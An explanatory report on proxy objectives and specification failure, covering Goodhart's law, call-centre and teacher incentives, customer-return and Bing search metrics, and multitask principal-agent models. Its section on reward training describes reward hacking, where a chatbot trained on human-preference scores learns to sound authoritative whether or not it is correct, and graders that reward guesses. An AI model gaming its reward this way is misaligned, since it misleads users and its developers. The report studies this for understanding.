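# Proxy objectives and specification failure in organisations and AI systems

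## What are proxy objectives and specification failure?

A proxy objective is a quantity that people measure and reward because the thing they want is hard to measure. Firms, schools and governments use proxies such as sales figures, exam grades and crime rates. AI developers use them too, since they usually train a system by adjusting it to increase some number. In both settings, the proxy can improve while what people want stays the same or gets worse.

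A call centre's managers might want to solve customers' problems and pay a bonus for short calls, because a short call often means a quick solution. But call handlers can also shorten a call by transferring the customer, giving half an answer or hanging up. Average call length then falls, but customers ring back because their problems haven't been solved.

Another example is a company that wants a chatbot to give good answers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so the company asks people which of two answers they prefer, builds a scoring program that predicts their choices, and trains the chatbot to score highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points to an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as features that reliably win human approval. The chatbot's score can therefore rise because its answers sound surer, whether or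 not they are right.

The same terms apply to both cases. The *target* is what the managers or the company want, such as solved problems or good answers. The *proxy* is what they measure and reward in its place, such as call length or the score. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly anything pushes behaviour towards doing well on the proxy. It can come from a bonus, from promoting whoever has the shortest calls, or from a training run that nudges a model towards higher scores many thousands of times. The *principal* sets the objective and the *agent* acts on it. Economists use these terms for delegated work. Rudner and Toner (2021) draw the parallel with machine learning in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introduction for policymakers. Calling a model an agent implies nothing about what it wants. A call handler knows about the bonus and can decide to ignore it, whereas training changes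 the model itself.

*Specification failure* occurs when pursuing a stated objective well does not produce what its author wanted. For example, the specification has failed if the call handler with the best figures leaves customers worst off. A handler who takes long calls and solves nothing is bad at the job, which is not a specification failure. *Reward misspecification* is specification failure in the reward that trains an AI system. *Gaming* is raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the target, and AI researchers usually call it reward hacking.

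Rudner and Toner distinguish between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system then does). In their machine example, a robot should move a mug without breaking anything, and its formula rewards keeping its distance from objects and penalises delay. In their office example, senior managers want staff to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend an annual training session, and staff attend but mostly ignore it.

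### Noisy, wrong, or spoiled by use

People complain of a "bad metric" when they may mean any of three faults, and the cures differ.

A measure can be noisy, meaning that it follows the target with some error. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, uses the example of height in basketball. Taller people tend to play better, but among the very tallest, the best player is unlikely to be the tallest. This error arises without anyone gaming the measure. A coach who picks players on height alone will do tolerably well on average but make mistakes at the extreme. Adding measures of skill and experience reduces those mistakes.

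A measure can also be wrong from the start. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted strong candidates, but the engineers trained the tool on the CVs of past hires, so it gave high ratings to applicants who resembled them. It marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The applicants had done nothing to cause this, and more data of the same kind would only have made the tool reproduce the old hiring pattern more faithfully. It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.

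A measure can also be sound until people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and who then makes the number of questions part of the grade. The correlation was real, presumably because students who were interested in the subject both asked more questions and learned more. Once questions count towards the grade, students also ask them without being interested, and some of these questions disrupt the lesson. The teacher could not have discovered this by checking the measure beforehand, because students had no reason to ask empty questions until the rule was announced.

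Real proxies often have all three faults at once. Call length varies with the difficulty of the problem, it counts from the first day against handlers who are patient with callers, and staff learn to manipulate it. Records from before the reward can help separate these faults. If call length was never related to whether problems were solved, the bonus did not cause the mismatch.

### Where the ideas come from

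V. F. Ridgway described the management version in 1956, in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarises Ridgway's cases, including one similar to the call centre. A public employment office judged its interviewers on the number of interviews they held, so they rushed and placed very few applicants in jobs. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so they picked easy ones as the month ran out and let urgent, harder ones wait. Ridgway thought quantitative measures were useful but objected to managers' undue confidence in them. He also doubted that more measures would solve the problem, since a worker with several must guess which trade-offs the employer would accept. The pressure doesn't have to come from pay. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*,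 the point later writers quote most is that staff read even a measure collected purely for information as a definition of what matters in the job. Management researchers now use the term "surrogation" for treating a measure as if it were the goal.

Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known title in management in 1975, with *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is a university that hopes for good teaching but rewards publications. This differs from the example of the teacher's question count because the university rewarded something other than what it hoped for from the start.

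Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, came to the subject in the same year through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the growth of the money stock to help control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure with the steadiest past relationship to national income, unadjusted for inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

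Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, seems to have reached the idea before Goodhart, in Manheim's judgement, although the journal version of his paper came out later. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) claimed that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. People now treat these two claims as one, known as Campbell's law.

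Police officers could raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves, by failing to record complaints. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, which damaged the justice system as well as the statistics. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought that achievement tests might be valuable indicators under normal teaching, which makes them a clear example of a measure that is sound until somebody rewards it. He called his evidence mostly anecdotal.

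The best-known wording came two decades later. Keith Hoskin wrote in 1996 that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern tightened this in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less informative about the student who holds it the more everyone expects one. Her "target" is the number that people have to hit, which is the proxy in this report's terms.

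Goodhart's own claim is narrower than the slogan. It concerns a relationship between two quantities that is estimated under one set of policies and then used for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains this with wedding rings. Ring sales predict weddings, and so predict births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would vanish even though nobody had cheated or pursued a bonus. The correlation was real, but it depended on the arrangements in force when the data were collected.

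Robert Lucas made a similar argument, known as the Lucas critique, but he also suggested a remedy, which neither the slogan nor Goodhart's sentence includes. If economists build people's likely reactions into a model, it may still hold after a policy changes.

The slogan also drops the words "tend to". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have weakened the old relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed to him most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen. Even this is weaker evidence than it looks, because an aggregate chosen for its excellent past fit has the most room to get worse, and some of that fit may have been luck. The slogan also omits his point that the authorities, who are the principals here,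 want to be seen to succeed, so they may keep a broken proxy and ignore manipulation of the figures by those they regulate.

*Overoptimisation* means pushing a proxy past the point where the target is highest, so that the target itself gets worse. Neither sentence claims that this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses Goodhart's name for overoptimisation and distinguishes four ways it happens.

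### How training on rewards works

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. To train it, developers choose a formula for scoring its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the score. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large amount of text, which Rudner and Toner describe as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for responding sensibly.

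In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, a program scores it with a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs that earned more reward more likely. In a computer game, the reward can be the points. Most of what people want from a chatbot has no such score, so developers have turned to human judgement instead. In one early experiment that Rudner and Toner recount, people watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from several hundred of these choices.

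Developers train language models from human feedback in much the same way:

1. The model, already trained on text, writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one. Here the developers swap "good" for "preferred by this reader, in the time available". A reader who cannot check a claim may well prefer the answer that makes it more confidently.
3. The developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a reader prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The proxy is now a prediction of a preference, and it squeezes the differing tastes of many readers into one scale.
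4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to raise its average r, minus a penalty: β × KL. KL divergence measures how far the model's spread of answers has moved from where it started, and β sets how much that movement costs. This step applies the optimisation pressure. With a large β the model barely changes; with a small one it goes wherever the score leads.

Goodhart's original sentence fits the fourth step better than the slogan does. A reward model may predict human choices quite accurately, but that accuracy is a regularity that held for the kind of answers people compared in step two, and training changes the answers. According to Wang and colleagues, a high score goes with real quality early on, but strong optimisation then moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features dominate the score. The KL penalty slows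 this drift, but it is also only a proxy, because it measures distance from the starting model rather than how unreliable the score is.

Two common variants replace one proxy with another. Developers can replace the human readers with another AI model, which is cheaper, but the reward then reflects that model's blind spots. Or they can use a program that checks the result, for example by running software tests or comparing an answer with the known solution to a maths problem. (Any automatic check that awards reward is a *grader*, including a reward model.) Persuasive writing is less likely to affect this kind of program than a human reader, but the program usually checks only the result, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation earns as much as a valid proof.

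Wang and colleagues write r\* for what the developers want from an answer and r̃ for the reward they use. Reward misspecification occurs whenever r̃ ranks answers differently from r\*. One swapped pair is enough, so practically every reward in use is misspecified, though most are harmless for most questions. They also define a "proxy gap", r\* − r̃, but the subtraction only makes sense if both are on the same scale. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score under r̃ would change the gap by ten and leave the trained model unchanged. The ordering is therefore the better guide, and the practical question is whether the swapped pairs are among the answers that training makes common.

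## What do customer-return metrics show about optimising a measure?

A "customer return" can be an item that a customer sends back or a customer who comes back to buy again. Firms want few returned items and many repeat customers, and use both counts as proxies for satisfaction and long-run profit. A shop can count returned parcels and repeat orders every week, but it has to wait years to learn what a customer was worth. Researchers have studied both counts alongside customers' later spending, so we can see where the counts stop tracking profit.

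### One return rate, two different profits

A hypothetical shop earns 20 on every item a customer keeps and loses 8 on every item returned. It receives 1,000 orders for one item each, and customers return 250 of the items. The shop earns 750 × 20 = 15,000 on the items they keep and loses 250 × 8 = 2,000 on the returns, which leaves 13,000.

The owner wants to cut the return rate from 25% to 15%. The manager could charge a fee for returns and demand more paperwork, which would put some people off ordering. Or the manager could publish a better size guide, so that more people order the right size first time.

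| | Orders | Returns | Return rate | Items kept | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 750 | 13,000 |
| Stricter policy | 800 | 120 | 15% | 680 | 12,640 |
| Better size guide | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 850 | 15,800 |

The stricter policy and the size guide both reduce the return rate to 15%, but the policy costs the shop 360 and the size guide earns it 2,800. Under the stricter policy, the shop handles 130 fewer returns, saving 8 on each, or 1,040 in total. It also sells 70 fewer items that customers keep, losing 20 on each, or 1,400 in total. The size guide turns 100 returns into sales, each worth 28 because the shop earns 20 and avoids losing 8.

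With N orders and a return rate of r, the shop's profit is N × (20 − 28r). The return rate affects only the part in brackets, so a manager who watches only that rate won't notice if N falls. At a return rate of 15%, the shop makes 15.8 per order, so the stricter policy would at least match the old profit if 823 or more of the 1,000 orders remained. A shop that refused every return would need 650 orders to match its old profit, but its return rate would be zero however many orders it had.

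The two policies differ in order volume, so the owner could use it as a *guardrail metric*, a measure that must not get worse while another improves. A rule to cut returns while keeping orders at 1,000 would exclude the stricter policy. This rule is cautious, since it would also exclude a policy that lost 100 orders but still raised profit to 14,220.

Order volume would be a poor main objective, though. Shehu, Papies and Neslin (2020), in *Free Shipping Promotions and Product Returns*, found that free shipping encourages customers to make riskier purchases, which raises the share of goods they send back. If such an offer brought the imaginary shop 1,200 orders with a return rate of 40%, profit would fall to 10,560 even before shipping costs.

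### What a low return rate can mean

A return is weak evidence that a customer disliked the goods. Customers return only about 5% of products because of defects, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can Product Returns Make You Money?*. Many order several sizes or colours, intending to keep one. The glasses seller Warby Parker and the clothing service Stitch Fix deliberately send more items than they expect customers to keep, so a high return rate is part of their service (Robertson, Hamilton and Jap, 2020, *Many (Un)happy Returns?*).

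The return rate can also fall for reasons that have little to do with satisfaction. Narayanan Janakiraman and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on return policies and found that giving customers more time to return goods probably leads to fewer returns. Janakiraman's explanation, which Steimer reports in *Sales Boost Strategies*, is that people with plenty of time put the decision off or forget about it. Some of them presumably keep goods they don't want, and a shop that treated the lower return rate as evidence of happier customers would wrongly count them as satisfied.

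Unlike the imaginary size guide, better product information has mixed effects in practice. *Managing Product Returns Within the Customer Value Framework* (Minnema, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on two features of shopping websites. Zoom tools, which let shoppers inspect fabric and small details, reduced returns. Alternative photographs, such as pictures of models wearing the clothes, increased returns and reduced net sales (purchases minus returns), perhaps because they gave shoppers unrealistic expectations. Overly positive customer reviews increased both purchases and returns, and left the retailer worse off overall because returns are expensive to process.

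There is also more than one way to calculate a return rate. Suppose a shop sells nine T-shirts at 10 each and one coat at 110, and the coat comes back. The rate is 10% by number of items and 55% by revenue. *A Comparison of Return Rate Calculation Methods* (El Kihal, Nurullayev and colleagues, 2021) compared rates based on items, revenue and profit contribution across more than 8 million transactions at 16 retailers. The methods gave rates that differed by 24.3% on average, so a ranking of retailers that use different methods may mean little.

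The same study found that the three rates moved similarly over time and were equally useful as early indicators of a retailer's performance. A shop can therefore track its own trend with any of them, provided it keeps using the same one. If a manager whose bonus depends on the return rate can choose the formula at the end of the year, the reported rate can fall without any change in customer behaviour.

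### Do easy returns pay?

A shop that makes returns easy accepts a higher return rate in the hope of more sales later. The best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Perceived Risk, Product Returns, and Optimal Resource Allocation* (Petersen and Kumar, 2014), supports a slightly different idea. It involved 26,000 customers of an online retailer over six months. The retailer sold clothes, shoes and accessories and gave refunds for any reason. It chose who received catalogues and emails based on how recently, how often and how much they had bought, and ignored what they sent back.

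Petersen and Kumar divided the customers into five groups. One received no marketing and another received the firm's usual marketing. Two more received marketing under benchmark approaches. For the last group, the researchers used a model that counted the cost of a customer's returns but also allowed for a benefit: a customer who has had a good experience of returning something may see less risk in buying again. strategy+business' *The Unexpected Benefits of Product Returns* gives the profit from each group after three years:

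| Marketing | Profit after three years |
|---|---|
| None | $1.22 million |
| The firm's usual approach | $1.25 million |
| Lower-earning benchmark | $1.42 million |
| Higher-earning benchmark | $1.53 million |
| Petersen and Kumar's model | $1.83 million |

The size of the gain depends on the comparison. *Measuring customer value?* (2015), an American Marketing Association press release, compares $1.8 million with $1.22 million, a gain of about half. But the retailer sent nothing to the $1.22 million group, so that gain includes the benefit of marketing to people at all. Against the better benchmark, the gain is about 20%. This agrees with the long-term gain of 19.7% that Minnema and colleagues, including Petersen, report over a conventional model that leaves returns out.

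strategy+business treats the result as an argument for leniency and mentions that the benchmark groups involved different return policies. The chapter by Minnema and colleagues describes a comparison between ways of allocating marketing, which fits Petersen and Kumar's own abstract better. The chapter also reports that profit lost to returns *fell* by 30.7% under the new model, while profit from purchases rose by 18.1% and marketing costs fell by 29.7%. The experiment is good evidence that a retailer should count returns when it decides which customers to pursue. It can't tell a retailer how lenient to be.

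The measure behind the model is *customer lifetime value*, a forecast of the profit a customer will bring. In the chapter's version it is:

P × Σ (purchases − returns − marketing) / (1 + d)^t

P is the probability that the customer is still active, the sum runs over future periods t, and d is a discount rate, equivalent to about 15% a year, that makes later profit count for less. "Purchases" means the expected profit from purchases, and "returns" means the expected loss from returns, including handling costs. Without the returns term, a customer who buys a lot and sends most of it back looks like one of the best. Customer selections made with and without that term had a correlation of only 0.27, so using the older measure, which leaves it out, often meant choosing different customers.

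In another field experiment, at a catalogue retailer, the same researchers directly compared a lenient return policy with a strict one. Purchases, profits and customer referrals were all higher under the lenient policy, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

*Return Shipping Policies of Online Retailers* (Bower and Maxham, 2012) used surveys and spending records from two field studies over four years to examine how return postage charges affect customers' later spending. Some retailers charge for a return only if they decide that the customer was at fault, assuming that customers will accept this as fair. Customers who paid for their own return had cut their spending at that retailer by 75% to 100% by the end of two years. Customers with free returns later spent 158% to 457% of what they had spent before. Taking customers' views of fairness into account did not reverse either result.

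Postage may not account for all of these large differences. Under a fault-based policy, customers pay when the retailer decides that they ordered the wrong thing or changed their minds. These customers may have been less suited to the shop from the start. The results are a good reason for a retailer to examine its own customers' spending after a charge, which Bower and Maxham recommend as a minimum, but a retailer that abolished the charge shouldn't expect spending to quadruple.

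In *Free-Riding Product Returns to Drive Profits*, Montaguti, Neslin and Valentini (2025) followed about 1,500 customers of an online fashion retailer over five years. Customers who returned goods tended to buy more later (the "virtuous cycle") but also to return more (the "vicious cycle"). The researchers used these estimates to calculate when to advertise and when to hold back and let the after-effect of a return produce some sales without further marketing. Their plan moved money from free delivery, which raised both sales and returns, to advertising that raised sales with less direct effect on returns. The gap between the two cycles was wider in the United States, where the firm's return policy was lenient, than in Denmark, Greece and Russia, where it was strict.

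Montaguti and colleagues warn that their results are correlations. Their sample also includes only customers who bought something at least once a year. It would leave out someone who had a miserable time returning a dress and never came back, so returns probably look better for later sales than they are. Still, earlier work they cite found an inverted U, in which later purchases rise with the number of returns up to a point and then fall. If that is right, the best number of returns is above zero, and a manager who keeps pushing the number down will eventually lose sales, which would be overoptimisation in the strict sense.

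Some ways of cutting returns seem not to reduce sales. *Smart Green Nudging* (von Zahn, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 117,304 participants at a European fashion retailer's online store. Telling shoppers about the environmental damage that returns cause reduced returns by 2.6% and did not reduce sales. In the imaginary shop, this would prevent six or seven of the 250 returns and add about 180 to profit. The effect is small, but because the researchers also measured sales, they could tell that the notice had not simply driven customers away.

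### The case against generous returns

Returns cost retailers a lot of money, and some customers abuse them. Robertson and colleagues cite figures showing that American shoppers returned about $369 billion of goods in 2018, roughly 10% of retail sales. They also mention an online fashion retailer that spent about $530 million on returns with sales of $500 million. Appriss Retail puts total returns for 2023 at about $743 billion, and losses from fraud and abuse at $101 billion. Appriss sells software for managing returns, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, and the loss figure depends on what counts as abuse.

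People disagree about which returns are acceptable. Robertson and colleagues asked 104 students and 30 executives at a retail conference to rate different returns from 1 (acceptable) to 6 (not acceptable). Both groups accepted the return of chipped china. Students gave an average rating of 3.70 to wearing a formal outfit to a wedding with the tags tucked in and then returning it, while executives gave it 5.33. The wedding guest may have been delighted with the outfit, which is another reason not to treat returns as complaints.

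According to Minnema and colleagues, a retailer should, as a rule of thumb, accept a return if it can recover more from the item than it costs the customer to send it back. A money-back guarantee becomes less profitable when customers gain more from using an item for free than they lose in the trouble of returning it, as might happen with a video camera needed for only one weekend.

Robertson and colleagues worry most that retailers are training customers to treat every purchase as provisional. El Kihal, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *Customer return rate evolution*, found evidence of such a habit in six years of records from an online fashion retailer. The average customer's return rate rose by 48% between the first purchase and the tenth. Return rates tended to be lower when customers had bought more items from the retailer, presumably because they knew the products better, but higher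 when they had sent back a larger share of past purchases. The second effect was stronger. A manager who ignored the rise would overestimate a customer's total value after ten purchases by about 40%. In the imaginary shop, a 48% rise would increase the return rate from 25% to 37% and cut the profit per order from 13 to 9.64.

Robertson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had verified the common assumption that easy returns bring loyalty. This was too strong, given the spending records that Bower and Maxham had already published. Robertson and colleagues also argue that a generous shop may win customers from its competitors while teaching those customers to expect the same treatment everywhere. Other shops would then have to match the policy, and all of them would end up with more returns. Studies of a single retailer can't settle this, because the first shop's records would show its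 extra sales but not the costs it had created for the others.

Retailers can treat customers differently according to their return history. Amazon has closed the accounts of people who return too much, and some shops use a risk score based on a customer's history to decide whether to accept a return. This deals with the wedding guest without charging everyone else, although shops that use a score will sometimes refuse an honest customer. Retailers also need to know what returns cost them, and Robertson and colleagues cite a survey in which only 32% of 117 leading retailers had calculated the full cost.

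### Customers who come back

The case for easy returns depends on customers coming back, so a company might want to measure how often they do instead. Microsoft chose a measure of this kind for its search engine, Bing, after an accident showed how misleading its other measures could be.

Bing tests changes by randomly dividing users between the current version and a new one and comparing what they do. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes one such experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

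The damage to the search results increased both queries and advertisement clicks. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements were now more relevant by comparison with the results.

The main long-term goals of Bing's executives included revenue per search and query share (Bing's share of searches across all search engines), and many projects had incentives to raise them. These goals were reasonable over several years, since a search engine that people like will attract more searches, but they were terrible guides to a short experiment. As Kohavi and colleagues remark, a team that took the numbers at face value would make the search results worse on purpose. Nobody at Bing had been gaming the measures, but a team under pressure to raise queries would have had a reason to leave the bug unfixed.

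The researchers then split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Splitting the total by session matters because a good change to the search engine should raise some parts and lower others.

Suppose a search engine has 1,000 users, who each start 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries a month. If a bug forces them to make 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22,000. If they gradually get fed up and start only 9 sessions a month, it falls to 19,800, below the original total, but an experiment that stopped after the first few weeks might have recorded only the rise.

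The number of users was no help in judging an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. If they assign half the users to each, the two counts will be about equal however good or bad the change is. (A large difference usually means that something has gone wrong with the experiment.)

Queries per session was an ambiguous measure. A rise may mean that users are struggling, and a fall may mean that they found the answer quickly or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore wanted this number to fall only if users were still completing their tasks, but Bing had no good way of identifying a task.

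Sessions per user became a key part of Bing's criterion for judging experiments, although the researchers would have preferred to count tasks per user. Satisfied users should come back more often, and users who get poor results have a reason to go elsewhere. The researchers also wanted to increase revenue without reducing measures such as sessions per user, so the metric was both a goal and a guardrail on revenue.

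This reasoning depends on Kohavi and colleagues' assumption that a better search engine will gain users over time, which they acknowledge a controlled experiment can't measure. They compare the bug to a shop raising its prices, where revenue goes up at first but customers later leave for competitors. Sessions per user is still a proxy, although it is closer to Bing's goal than queries were.

### How sessions per user could fail

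Kohavi and colleagues suggest distrusting any measure that would be easy to improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business. Queries per user fails this test because hiding the right answer can raise it. Sessions per user does better, but it is easy to think of ways it could go wrong. A firm can also check a measure against its past experiments. Developers who use users' approval as a training reward for an AI model need a similar test.

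Many people use whichever search engine their browser opens, out of habit. If the results get slightly worse, they may keep using it for months, and sessions per user will hardly change. Randomly assigning users to the old or new results doesn't solve this, because people in both groups have the same habits. The team would see no difference in visits and might wrongly conclude that users hadn't noticed any difference in quality.

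A change can also make leaving harder. Suppose a new version of a search engine becomes the default on all of a user's devices, or hides the setting to undo this. People with that version may well start more sessions than people without it, and the experiment will correctly show that the change caused the increase. But the extra sessions happen because switching takes effort, so they aren't evidence that anyone is more satisfied. Reminders and loyalty points could have a similar effect. To check for this, a team could look separately at people who can switch easily, or ask a sample of users whether they found what they wanted.

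Under the 30-minute rule, someone who looks for a train time, gives up and tries again after lunch has started two sessions, while someone who finds the train time and the ticket price at the first attempt has started one. Bad results can therefore increase sessions per user, much as they increased queries, but only if the user is patient enough to come back to the same search engine.

Small changes in loyalty are also hard to detect. Kohavi and colleagues found that running experiments longer did not give more precise estimates of the effect on several of Bing's key metrics. A team that can't get a clear result from the measure it trusts will be tempted to use one that responds faster, such as clicks or queries, but metrics of that kind improved when the search results broke.

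Outside an experiment, average sessions per user can rise because people leave. Suppose 600 people start 12 sessions a month and another 400 start only 2, for an average of 8. If all 400 occasional users stop using the search engine, the average rises to 12, while the total falls from 8,000 sessions to 7,200. Similarly, the stricter policy in the imaginary shop improved the return rate partly because people who might have sent something back no longer ordered. In both cases, the firm can catch the mistake by checking the total alongside the average and continuing to count the people who left.

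## Why does rewarding part of a goal draw effort away from the rest?

A manager could improve the imaginary shop's return rate by driving customers away, because it didn't measure the number of orders. Measures of many jobs have the same weakness, because only some of the work is easy to count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding the countable part can do harm even if nobody cheats and the count is perfectly accurate. People have limited time and attention, so a bonus affects what they work on as well as how hard they work.

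Holmström and Milgrom (1991) used the example of a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills that were tested. In the standard economic model, the agent (here, the teacher) had only one task, so the model could represent the supporters' argument but not the opponents'.

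### A bonus for half the job

Suppose a teacher puts effort e1 into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort e2 into higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The burden of this effort on the teacher is ½ × (e1² + e2² + e1·e2). The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The e1·e2 term makes the tasks *substitutes*, meaning that more work on one makes extra work on the other harder.

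The teacher likes the job and gains 1 from each unit of either kind of effort. The school adds a bonus of b for each unit of e1. The school's target is e1 + 3·e2.

The teacher increases each kind of effort until another unit costs as much as it brings in:

e1 + ½·e2 = 1 + b

e2 + ½·e1 = 1

Each 1 added to the bonus therefore raises e1 by 1.33 and lowers e2 by 0.67, until e2 reaches zero.

| Bonus b | Measured effort e1 | Unmeasured effort e2 | Target if unmeasured work is worth 3 | Target if it is worth 1.5 |
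|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a bonus of 1, the teacher works harder overall and measured effort triples, but the school gets less of what it wants. If unmeasured work is worth 1.5 instead of 3, the same change in behaviour gives the school more of what it wants. Evidence that a bonus has shifted effort is therefore not enough to show that the bonus is harmful, because that also depends on how much the unmeasured work is worth.

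The general condition compares what the school gains with what it loses. B1 and B2 are the values of another unit of measured and unmeasured work. C12 is how much a unit of one task raises the cost of the next unit of the other, and C22 is how quickly unmeasured work gets harder as the teacher does more of it. Each extra unit of measured work displaces C12/C22 units of unmeasured work, so a small bonus helps only if:

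B1 > B2 × C12/C22

Here C12 is ½ and C22 is 1, so each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. The bonus breaks even when a unit of unmeasured work is worth 2.

The condition assumes that the teacher would do some unmeasured work without a bonus, since otherwise the bonus would have nothing to displace. But if teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, C12 is negative, and a bonus for test results leads the teacher to teach more of both.

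### How large should the bonus be?

Holmstrom and Milgrom judge a contract by the value of the work minus its cost to the agent, because an employer has to pay people enough to accept the job. When unmeasured work is worth 1.5, a bonus of 1 raises the target by 0.33. But it also raises the teacher's cost, after allowing for enjoyment of the work, by 0.67. The school and the teacher are worse off between them, even though the target has gone up. Their formula for the best bonus is:

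b = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

In the denominator, r is how much the teacher dislikes risk, σ² is the random error in the test, and C11 is how quickly measured work gets harder. If the test is perfectly accurate, σ² is zero and the best bonus is 1 − 1.5 × ½ = 0.25. If r·σ² is 1, the best bonus falls to 0.14, because a teacher whose pay depends partly on luck wants compensation for the risk.

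Displacement can make the bonus negative, while random error can only shrink it. When unmeasured work is worth 3, the formula gives a bonus of −0.5, so the school should dock the teacher's pay for good test results. This would be absurd in practice because the teacher could easily arrange for worse results. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if agents can freely lower their measured performance, the best bonus may be zero even when the measure is perfectly reliable.

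### A measure that responds like the target

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that reward something other than the principal's objective. He concluded that they generally fall short of the best possible result, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. How far they fall short depends on how similarly the agent's actions affect the rewarded measure and the objective.

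Suppose half the calls to a call centre are hard and half are easy. An extra unit of effort is worth 2 to the firm on a hard call and nothing on an easy one. The handler can tell which is which, but the manager can't. One measure gives the handler 2 points for each unit of effort on a hard call and none on an easy call. Another does the reverse. Averaged over all calls, each unit of effort adds 1 point to either measure and 1 to the firm's gain.

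If effort e on a call costs the handler ½e² and the firm pays 1 per point, the handler puts 2 units of effort into each call that earns points. With the first measure, the firm gains 4 on every hard call, and the handler's effort costs 2. With the reversed measure, the same effort goes into easy calls and the firm gains nothing.

A strong correlation in past records, such as the one between wedding rings and births, doesn't show what will happen once people act on the measure. Baker's statistic instead compares how much the agent's action changes the measure with how much it changes the target, across the situations the agent meets. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their model covers his case too, since effort in different situations can count as different tasks.

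### When weak incentives are best

These models help explain why so many people earn a fixed wage, even in jobs where employers could measure some of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of home renovation. Builders often finish late, which can be very disruptive, but their contracts with homeowners rarely include clauses that pay them for finishing on time, though similar clauses are common in commercial construction.

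In a simple model, a builder can spend each hour on either speed or care, and is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. The homeowner can measure speed but not care, and a job done with no care is worthless. Any bonus for speed means an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends no time on care. The homeowner therefore does best to offer a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

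This result is more extreme than the teacher's case because effort moves freely from one task to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can use deadlines more safely because their projects are more standardised and these buyers can check quality. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that homeowners often change their plans and this could make a deadline clause useless.

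Ownership can also change which incentives work. In some fast-food chains, franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. A franchisee benefits from keeping the restaurant valuable, which helps offset the pull of a strong reward for current sales. A salaried manager given the same reward might neglect the restaurant's long-term value.

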